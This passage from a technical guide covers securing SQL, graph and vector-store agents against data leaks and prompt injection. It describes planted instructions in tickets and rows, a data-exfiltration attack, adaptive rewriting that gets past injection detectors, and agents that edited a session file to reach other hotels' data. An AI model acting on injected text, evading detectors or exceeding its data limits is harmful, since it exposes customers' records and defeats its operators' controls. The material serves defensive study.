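In PostgreSQL, the firm could give each clerk a separate database login and base the policy on the login's name. An ordinary query can't change which login opened the connection. Separate logins are manageable for 400 staff but awkward for thousands of customers. If the firm instead signs in with a powerful shared account and then switches to the clerk's role, the agent's query could switch back. If the firm keeps the session value, it has to stop the agent from running free-form SQL or block every command and function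 that changes settings.

Connection pools create another risk. Opening a database connection takes time, so many programs keep a pool of open connections and reuse them. If the program doesn't reset the clerk's number before reusing a connection, the next clerk's query runs with the previous clerk's number. Baig and colleagues note that the SQL would be correct and the audit trail would show nothing wrong. They avoided the problem in a hotel management system by opening a new connection for each request, which took a median of 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query. Their connection ran through a VPN, so the delay would be shorter in many systems. They now think resetting the number each time would be better, although they haven't built that.

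Even when software receives an agent's identity safely, it has to use that identity to decide which records the agent can read. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a service that correctly identified each agent but then checked only which tenant it belonged to, so an agent with a low trust level could fetch a record belonging to another group of agents in the same company. The developers fixed this on 31 May 2026, and 36 further attempts at such access all failed.

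### What row rules can miss

The gap in Microsoft's sample code showed that a policy covers only its own table, so a join can still lead from a permitted row to another customer's data. Baig and colleagues found this risk in the hotel system, where a booking at one hotel could point to a guest record created by another. In the worst case they measured, 15.72% of rows crossed between hotels, and every crossing record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number. About two fifths of the links between tables crossed between hotels at least once.

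A policy can also hide too much. More than three quarters of the rows in one of the hotel system's large tables had no hotel number, so the filter excluded them for everyone. This leaks no data, but an agent that totals the remaining rows will give a wrong answer without any error message.

Hidden rows may also affect how long a query takes. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) studies systems that store several tenants' data in one index and filter out what the user may not see. Earlier researchers had shown that query times can reveal whether a hidden row contains a value the attacker guessed. The paper extends the method to recovering hidden data from PostgreSQL. An attacker would need precise timings, which are harder to get through a chat window because the model's response time varies. Code that the agent runs close to the database could time queries more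 accurately.

### The clerk's part of the graph

The clerk uses the graph to look up a customer's devices and account manager. Neo4j's access controls separate the right to traverse from the right to read. A database account that may traverse a node can find it and follow relationships through it, but needs the read right to see its properties, such as a name. An administrator can also deny access to individual properties. The firm might let the clerk's agent traverse customers, accounts, devices and staff, and read names and account numbers, but deny it access to home addresses. It would give the agent no rights on nodes that record investigations.

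Rights based on labels can't separate the clerk's 40 customers from the other 860, because they all have the label `Customer`. The firm could add a second label for each team and grant access by team. This would be simpler to maintain than separate rules for every clerk, but it would let colleagues see each other's customers. Another option is an engine like PuppyGraph's, which looks up each user's filters in a table.

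Permission to traverse nodes can reveal that they exist, which an administrator may not expect. Suppose the agent may traverse investigation nodes but not read them. If an attacker asks how an employee is connected to the head of security, the agent can report a path of two relationships through a node with no visible name. A count of the investigation nodes linked to that employee returns 1, so the attacker learns that there is an investigation linked to the employee.

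Removing the right to traverse takes the node out of both answers, but other data can still reveal it. If a program has stored `open_cases: 1` on the employee's own node, anyone who may read that property learns that the employee has an open case. A clerk can also compare answers with a manager. If the clerk's agent counts 11 nodes around an employee and the manager's counts 12, one node is hidden from the clerk.

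The firm also has to restrict stored procedures, because some run with more rights than the person who calls them.

Neo4j has long reserved these role-based controls for its paid Enterprise edition, while every account in the free Community edition has an administrator's rights. A firm using Community therefore can't rely on account permissions to hide data from the agent, though it should confirm this for its own version. It could instead give the agent a separate server with a copy of only the part of the graph the agent needs.

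The Enterprise controls have also had flaws. One let users discover restricted property values. Neo4j lists another involving incorrect privileges in composite databases, which combine several graphs into one. It rated the second flaw low severity and fixed it in versions 5.26.22 and 2026.02.

More serious flaws affected Neo4j's GraphQL library, which lets developers write access rules in the layer between an application and the graph. In one, rated critical, the library didn't enforce some authentication rules on fields that run custom Cypher. In another, filters reversed the meaning of "none". Version 7.6.4 fixes both, and 7.6.7 fixes a later flaw in how the library evaluates authentication conditions. A database login with narrow permissions would have limited what users could reach through these flaws, so it's worth restricting the login even when the application has its own access rules.

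### Separating tenants in the vector store

The clerk's agent searches general help articles and private notes about individual customers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that whoever can read the vector store can read the documents, citing 2023 research showing that most of a text can be recovered from its embedding. A company may overlook this and treat the embeddings as less sensitive than the notes because they are only numbers. The same source notes that early releases of several vector databases had no authentication.

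The firm can give each customer a separate collection of embeddings or keep all the notes in one collection and filter them by a customer number in each note's metadata. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) cites Amazon's guidance, which recommends either separate indexes or filters.

Separate collections suit Harlow Dental's own chat window. The program searches one collection for Harlow Dental and one for the general articles, and its credentials don't open any others. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) tested a system with three isolated tenants, and none of the attack prompts extracted another tenant's data. The experiment covered only attacks through the model, so it doesn't show what happens if someone steals a credential.

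The clerk would need 41 collections, one for each of 40 customers and one for the general articles, so a shared collection with a filter is more practical here. The program should take the customer numbers for the filter from the clerk's login and add them to every search, because planted text could change the numbers if the model chose them.

In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) measured the effect of such a filter. They created 300 documents for three tenants and sent 300 queries in which a user from one tenant looked for another's documents. Without access control, 98% to 100% of the queries returned at least one forbidden passage; with it, none did. They also tried 90 prompt injections in each arrangement, varying whether the user's application or the company's server controlled the search.

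| Who controls the search | Leaks without access control | Leaks with access control |
|---|---|---|
| The user's application | 80% | 0% |
| The company's server | 62% | 0% |

The two setups that scored zero don't offer equal protection. If the user's application applies the filter, an attacker who controls that application can skip it and call an unfiltered search. If the server applies the filter, the user can still choose the question but can't change the filter.

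The experiment changed the access control but kept the same documents and model, so it is good evidence that the control caused the difference. As with Thornton's check, though, a result of zero is expected if each document is labeled with the correct owner and the login system identifies the user correctly.

Applying a filter too late can make the search much worse. Some vector stores find the nearest passages first and then remove those the user isn't allowed to see. Arceo and Narsing retrieved five times as many passages as they needed, filtered them, and measured how many of the five correct results remained.

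| Passages in the store | Share of correct results found |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 0.2% |

In the larger stores, other tenants' passages filled nearly all the places in the search results before the filter removed them. Nothing leaked, but the user got almost no useful results. Arceo and Narsing recommend stores that filter during the search, including pgvector. Developers should still test this, because pgvector's faster approximate indexes can also find candidates first and filter them afterwards.

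If the firm keeps the embeddings in PostgreSQL, it can protect them with the same kind of row policy as the tickets. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) tested their own design of this type on 50,000 documents. They report no leaks between tenants and 74% lower latency for searches limited to one tenant, so the filter need not slow the search.

### Forged claims of privilege

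If the database enforces the clerk's rights, a false claim about the clerk's identity should achieve nothing. Wang and colleagues tested planted claims about users' identities and rights, which succeeded in 24% to 56% of attempts on the four open-source agents and in none on Databricks or BigQuery.

Access control may explain some of this difference. The open-source agents used SQLite databases, which have no user accounts and so could not block a query for lack of permission. Databricks and BigQuery limited access through their own permission systems, but they also used different models, prompts and program code. On DB-GPT, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced the success rate to 0% with the same unprotected SQLite files, so database permissions aren't necessary for that result. Databricks' frequent references to its policy also suggest that the agent stopped many attempts before database permissions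 could block them.

To isolate the effect of permissions, researchers would have to run the same agent, model and attacks twice, once with a broad login and once with the user's own rights. Baig and colleagues came closer to this, but changed the agent's tool instead of its database role. In their experiment, a user is allowed to see data from three hotels and is working on one. The agent receives a plausible request to include figures from another of the three for comparison.

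In one version, the tool takes a hotel number as an argument and checks it against the user's rights. In another, the tool doesn't have that argument, and the server gets the hotel number from the session. A third version keeps the argument but adds an instruction not to retrieve other hotels' data.

| Version | Trials | Agent tried to get the other hotel's data | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
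| Hotel number, checked against the user's rights | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| No hotel number | 56 | 24 | 12 |
| Hotel number and an instruction | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The user was entitled to the data, so the check never stopped the agent. The system failed to limit the agent to the data the task needed, but calling this a leak is debatable, since a manager of three hotels might reasonably want the comparison. The harm would be clearer if the request came from planted text and the agent then sent the figures to an outsider.

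All 12 successes in the second version came from agents that could also run commands on the computer and edited the file that recorded which hotel the session belonged to. None went through the tool, so removing the argument worked. But the limit has to be stored where the agent can't write, just as an SQL query must not be able to change the clerk's number.

The instruction reduced successful attacks on the Claude models from 18 out of 18 to none. But Baig and colleagues tested it only on Claude and three GPT-5.6 models, which had resisted all of the more obvious injections. They didn't test it on GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both obeyed a fake system message in 18 out of 18 trials. The 0% attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that an instruction would protect a company using a more easily fooled model.

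### An honest user's rights

If the agent had only the clerk's rights, an attacker could reach just 40 of the 900 customers. But permissions can't stop an injected agent from misusing data its user is allowed to read, as the planted article about card readers showed.

*OMNI-LEAK* (2026) describes a system in which an SQL agent can read a private table of employee records on behalf of privileged users. While answering a harmless question, the agent follows malicious instructions in stored text to collect every social security number to be sent to an outside email address. The database allows the query because the user has permission to read the table. The firm could limit the agent's permissions by task, so that a question about holiday dates never gives it access to social security numbers, but it would have to predict which data each task requires.

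*MCP-38* (2026) warns that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined rights of all the agent's tools. If the clerk's agent also had an email tool that could write to anyone, an attacker could use it to send 40 customers' details out of the firm.

Saved answers carry the same risk as a shared cache, because the agent may reuse a manager's query result for the clerk. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) proposes recording which tables and columns each saved result came from and checking that record before reusing the result. A parser extracts the record from the executed query, so the model can't leave anything out. The test with a real agent covered only nine exchanges, and views or stored functions may hide the original columns from the parser.

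### The cost of narrow rights

Every restriction needs maintenance. If the support firm has five kinds of job, four kinds of agent task and three stores, it would need 60 sets of rights (5 × 4 × 3) to give every combination its own role. Row policies reduce this number because one policy can serve every clerk, but someone has to keep the table of assignments accurate. If a clerk changes teams and nobody updates the table, the database will continue to enforce the rights for the old team.

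Developers also tend to add rights more readily than they remove them. *MCP-38* describes servers that request more permissions as they gain features but keep those permissions after the features are removed. The firm can counter this by giving rights an expiry date and removing those the agent hasn't used for several months, though doing so may occasionally break a report that someone runs once a year.

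Row filters can also slow queries down. Baig and colleagues compared ways to check each row against a list of three permitted hotels. One took a median of 5,781 milliseconds because it kept the database from using its index efficiently. Another returned the same rows in 101 milliseconds. The filter in their live system took about one second with ten hotels on the list but ten seconds with fifteen, because the database switched to a worse method of finding the rows. The same could happen with a filter for a clerk who has 40 customers.

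That live system applies the filter in application code, so any program that connects to the database another way can read every hotel's data. Baig and colleagues built a stronger version with restricted views and tested it on a local copy, where the database rejected direct queries on the tables. They hadn't installed it in the live database because that required formal approval. Other companies probably face similar obstacles, especially when the team that builds the agent doesn't run the database.

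Rights are hardest to limit for exploratory analysis. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) counts a question as permitted for a role if the correct query, written by an expert, needs only that role's rights. This works for a benchmark, where the correct query already exists. An analyst at the support firm looking for the cause of repeated card reader failures doesn't yet know which tables matter. With narrow rights, the agent may miss the answer, or the analyst may have to request access several times in an afternoon.

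The firm could give the analyst a view that covers all 900 customers but contains only device models, repair dates and fault codes. That would be enough to find a faulty model. If the analyst then needs to know which customers own it, the firm can grant access to their names for a day.

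## Keeping query results from steering later actions

A permitted query can return planted text, such as the recall procedure in the support firm's card reader article. Query checks and narrow permissions don't stop the agent from following that text if its actions stay within its user's rights.

To stop this attack, the firm has to control what happens after a query returns data. It can keep the retrieved text away from the model that chooses the next action, inspect the text first, restrict where the data may go, or ask a person to approve changes. It also needs to limit what one user can learn over many permitted queries.

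### A model that never sees the data

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. One of its case studies is an agent that writes SQL, analyses the results in Python and repeats both steps until it judges the answer good enough.

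In the naive design, the model has full access to the database, reads every result and can run any Python code. This lets people who know neither SQL nor Python get an analysis, but text planted in a database row can redirect the agent at every step.

A safer design keeps the rows away from the model. The model receives the question and the schema, then writes an SQL query and a Python program. The program analyses the rows and shows the user a table or chart. If a ticket contains instructions, the program treats them as a string to count or sort. An outsider therefore can't inject a prompt through the rows, although a hostile user can still type one into the question.

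A developer could easily undo this protection by accident, for example by showing the model sample rows along with the schema, as LangChain's tutorial does. Error messages can also carry a stranger's text, since PostgreSQL quotes text that it can't convert to a number. The program should therefore withhold sample rows from the model and pass on only the error's code.

A user can still get the model to write harmful Python, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also put the interpreter in a sandbox that allows only the connections it needs. This stops the code from altering production systems or sending data to an outside server, and they expect no loss of usefulness. The code can still reveal private data through its permitted output, such as a chart.

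### The loss of follow-up queries

Hiding the rows limits the agent much more. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the agent can no longer judge whether the data answers the question. It can still write a single query and chart the results, but it may not notice that the query returned nothing because it searched for "card reader" when the term in the database is "payment terminal".

Suppose a manager asks why card reader failures rose in March. An ordinary agent might find that one reader model accounts for most of the failures, then check that model's firmware. An agent that can't see the first result has to plan both steps in advance.

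The developer can restore some of this ability by adding a branch to the Python program that examines firmware if one model accounts for more than half of the failures. The program could also return numbers to the agent, since a number can't contain an instruction. An attacker could still distort the numbers by filing false tickets.

For free text, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe designs in which a separate model without tools reads each document and returns a tightly restricted answer. At the support firm, this model could label each ticket "pairing", "power" or "other", and the main agent could use the labels to choose another query. An attacker could get a malicious ticket mislabelled, but that ticket couldn't affect how the model reads the next one. This approach works for counting faults but not for summarising a complaint, where the staff member needs the details.

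A less strict design lets the agent read the data but makes it commit to a list of tool calls first. For the question about Harlow Dental's card reader, the plan might be to search the help articles and write an answer. The planted article could make the answer wrong, but the program would refuse to search the graph or post a comment because neither call was in the plan. The protection is weaker if the plan includes posting a comment, because the article could influence what the agent writes in it.

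### A second model that checks the results

LangShield instead lets the agent read any results that pass inspection by its second model, the LLM guard. The guard has no database access, and if it reports an attack, the program stops.

Pedro and colleagues tested three versions on 60 malicious prompts from the security analysts they had hired. The table shows the share each version detected.

| What the guard worked with | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
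|---|---|---|
| The query results | 55% | 98% |
| The results and the user's question | 88% | 95% |
| Both, plus a written "thought" before its verdict | 100% | 93% |

The question probably helped GPT-3.5 recognise text unrelated to the user's request. GPT-4 didn't benefit, but its drop from 98% to 93% is a difference of only three prompts.

Pedro and colleagues chose the third version with GPT-3.5 and added a smaller, faster detector in front of it. This combination caught all but five of 1,120 malicious prompts (99.55%). The guard raised no false alarms on 150 harmless query results.

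These are good results, but the tests were fairly easy. The larger set included prompts that a language model generated from the analysts' work, so many were probably variations on the same ideas. GPT-4 wrote the harmless results. Real support tickets contain legitimate requests, such as "please delete my old account", that are harder to distinguish from an attack. Even if the 150 results were typical, a check with a 2% false alarm rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms on them. At 5,000 checks a day, that rate would interrupt 100 harmless answers.

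The small detector reduced the total time for the 60 malicious prompts from 147 to 64 seconds, because the program skips the language model when the detector finds an attack. A harmless result has to pass both checks, so the detector would add time to most ordinary queries.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

A fixed test set measures how well a detector recognises existing attacks, but a real attacker can keep changing the wording until one version gets through. If the detector misses 5 of every 1,120 variations, a script that tries variations at random would need about 224 attempts on average to find one that works, and an attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer.

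*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers of this kind. To get past the detectors, a language model repeatedly rewrote an attack, using the detector's verdict and confidence score to guide the next version. More than 90% of these attacks succeeded against detectors from Protect AI, Meta (PromptGuard) and Google (Model Armor), and 71% succeeded against a fourth, PIGuard. Protect AI's detector appears to belong to the same family as the small detector in LangShield.

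One of the successful texts claimed that a new company policy required staff to delete a tracking file after rescheduling a meeting. It looked like an ordinary office procedure, much like the recall note in the support firm's article. A detector that blocked all such text would also block many real procedures.

An outsider who files tickets at the support firm wouldn't see the guard's confidence score, so these rates may overstate the immediate danger. But the outsider could download a public detector and practise on it. Entrants in a competition run by Nasr and colleagues also got past every detector, producing 123 successful injections even in the strictest setting.

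Nasr and colleagues also showed that testing against a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. Against two defences that emphasise the user's real request, attacks from a standard set succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks that adapted to the defences succeeded over 95% of the time. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) describes another detector, DataSentinel, as robust against attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case they tried, which is stronger evidence because they designed their attacks specifically to defeat it.

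More recent work supports this. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with over 20,000 adaptive attacks, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary program code checked each response before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the researchers had embedded the secrets themselves, and a filter is much easier to write when the developer knows what to look for. Harlow Dental's phone number is harmless in an answer to its own clerk but private in an answer to another customer, so the support firm's filter would also have to check who may see each fact.

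None of these tests targeted LangShield's complete guard, so its success rate against an adaptive attacker is unknown. A detector can still stop careless attacks, but the support firm shouldn't give an agent more rights because a detector is in place. To test its own guard, the firm could use the method in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), in which a language model revises failed attacks over ten rounds.

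### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control restricts where data can go, even if the model has obeyed an attacker. Each piece of data carries a label, and software copies the label to anything the agent derives from it. At the support firm, the list of card reader owners would be labelled "staff only", and the software would block the agent from posting it on a ticket that a customer can read.

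Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, recommend this as the first advanced control for a company to adopt. It is the only control in their survey that covers both leaks assembled from several steps and facts inferred across sessions. They base that conclusion on a mapping of the literature, not an experiment, and classify the technology as still emerging.

The labels can also block legitimate work. If the agent reads a staff-only note before drafting a reply to Harlow Dental, the software may be unable to determine whether the note influenced the reply. The safe choice is to label the whole reply "staff only", so somebody has to review it before the customer can see it.

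### A budget for the support firm's graph

An attacker who maps the graph through ordinary questions doesn't need to plant any text. The firm can slow the mapping by limiting each user to 50 graph queries or 200 different nodes a day.

To see whom these limits would stop, suppose an honest analyst is investigating 150 card readers that failed in March. The readers belong to 60 customers with one account each, so the analyst needs to see 150 + 60 + 60 = 270 nodes. The agent checks 12 possible causes with five queries each, or 60 queries. The table compares this investigation with attacks on the firm's graph of 10,000 nodes.

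| Activity | Queries | Different nodes | Days at 50 queries a day | Days at 200 nodes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the whole graph | 500 | 10,000 | 10 | 50 |
| Map three hops around one person | 65 | Up to 457 | 2 | Up to 3 |
| Investigate the card readers | 60 | 270 | 2 | 2 |
| Find a hidden credit limit by counting | Up to 14 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Find one person's neighbours | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

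Either limit gives the firm more time to notice someone copying the whole graph. But both would interrupt the analyst on the first day, and neither would stop an attacker from finding a credit limit or one person's neighbours. Raising the node limit to 300 would let the analyst finish in a day, but the attacker could then map three hops in two days. The firm could give analysts a higher limit than other staff, although this would make their accounts more valuable to steal.

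Another approach is to limit how much can be revealed about each record. *PlanTwin* (2026) describes a system that scores each field by how much it helps identify an object. The system adds up the scores of the new fields it reveals about each object and blocks further disclosure beyond a threshold. Suppose the support firm assigns 1 point to a device model, 3 to a phone number and 4 to an account manager's name, with a limit of 6 points per customer. The analyst can see the device models of all 60 customers, but an attacker can't get both Harlow Dental's phone number and its account manager's name. The same limit blocks a clerk who needs both to arrange a call between them. *PlanTwin* presents its limit as a practical rule and doesn't claim a full mathematical guarantee.

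A cumulative limit may also take effect too late. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of agents that exchange messages, found that about 62% of first-time disclosures happened between the first and third of 20 steps. An attacker deliberately collecting a graph would keep finding new data for longer, but a limit that takes effect after dozens of queries won't protect a secret that leaks in the second query.

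### Minimum groups and noisy answers

For totals and counts, a program can refuse queries about groups of fewer than, say, ten customers. Differencing gets around this rule by using two large groups, so the program would also have to refuse any group that differs by fewer than ten customers from one the user has already asked about. This would also stop the analyst from comparing March's failures with and without one unusual customer. An attacker might still combine answers about three or more groups that differ enough to be allowed.

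Differential privacy adds enough noise to each answer that, if two databases differ only in one customer's records, the probability of getting any particular set of answers differs between them by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy but requires more noise.

One customer can change a count of customers by at most 1. The standard method adds noise with a typical size (standard deviation) of √2 / ε, which is about 14 when ε = 0.1. If 430 of the firm's 900 customers have a credit limit above £5,000, an answer of 444 is still useful to an analyst. But an attacker who asks how many customers named Harlow Dental have such a limit can't tell whether the true answer is 0 or 1.

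The attacker could repeat the question and average the answers. After 10,000 answers with fresh noise, the typical error would fall from 14 to 0.14, which is small enough to reveal the value. In an experiment in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026), an attacker who made 16 queries reconstructed the hidden values four to five times more accurately when the system added fresh noise to each answer than when it repeated a stored noisy answer. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) found a similar pattern when companies disguised the same prices in 16 linked questions to a language model.

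Storing answers doesn't help if the attacker asks a slightly different question each time, so the firm also needs a total privacy budget. In the simplest accounting, the budget used is the sum of the queries' ε values. If the analyst has a total budget of 1 and splits it equally over 60 queries, each count has a typical error of √2 × 60, or about 85 customers. That is more than 9% of the firm's customers and could hide the cause of the failures. Lahjouji and Colaco regard accounting for an agent's whole session as an open problem.

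Differential privacy also suits only questions about groups. A clerk who needs Harlow Dental's phone number can't use a noisy version of it.

### Asking a person to approve writes

The firm can also have a person approve an action before the agent takes it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it impractical to approve every step of an SQL agent's work. If the support firm's staff ask 500 questions a day and the agent runs six queries for each, they would have to review 3,000 queries a day. They would soon tire and approve queries without reading them. If only 20 of those questions lead to a write, with one write each, requiring approval only for writes would leave 20 decisions a day.

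The program should build each approval request from the actual tool call, because a manipulated model may describe the call misleadingly. In the card reader attack, the staff member would see that the agent was about to post a list of customers and their account managers on an unrelated customer's ticket. Having only asked how to fix a card reader, they would have good reason to refuse. For an SQL update, the program can first count the matching rows and include the number in the request, so a change to 900 email addresses would stand out.

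A person may still approve a harmful action when the harmful part is hard to see. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an agent could hide private data in an email using characters that don't appear on screen. The program can remove these characters before showing or sending the text. Requiring approval for writes also doesn't stop the agent from giving a false answer or revealing a private record directly to a hostile user.

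An agent that runs overnight, like the one that encrypted customers' email addresses in TrendAI's test, has nobody available to approve its actions. The firm running the agent could queue its changes for approval in the morning. If the agent only needs to prioritise tickets, a write tool limited to that job is safe enough to run without approval.
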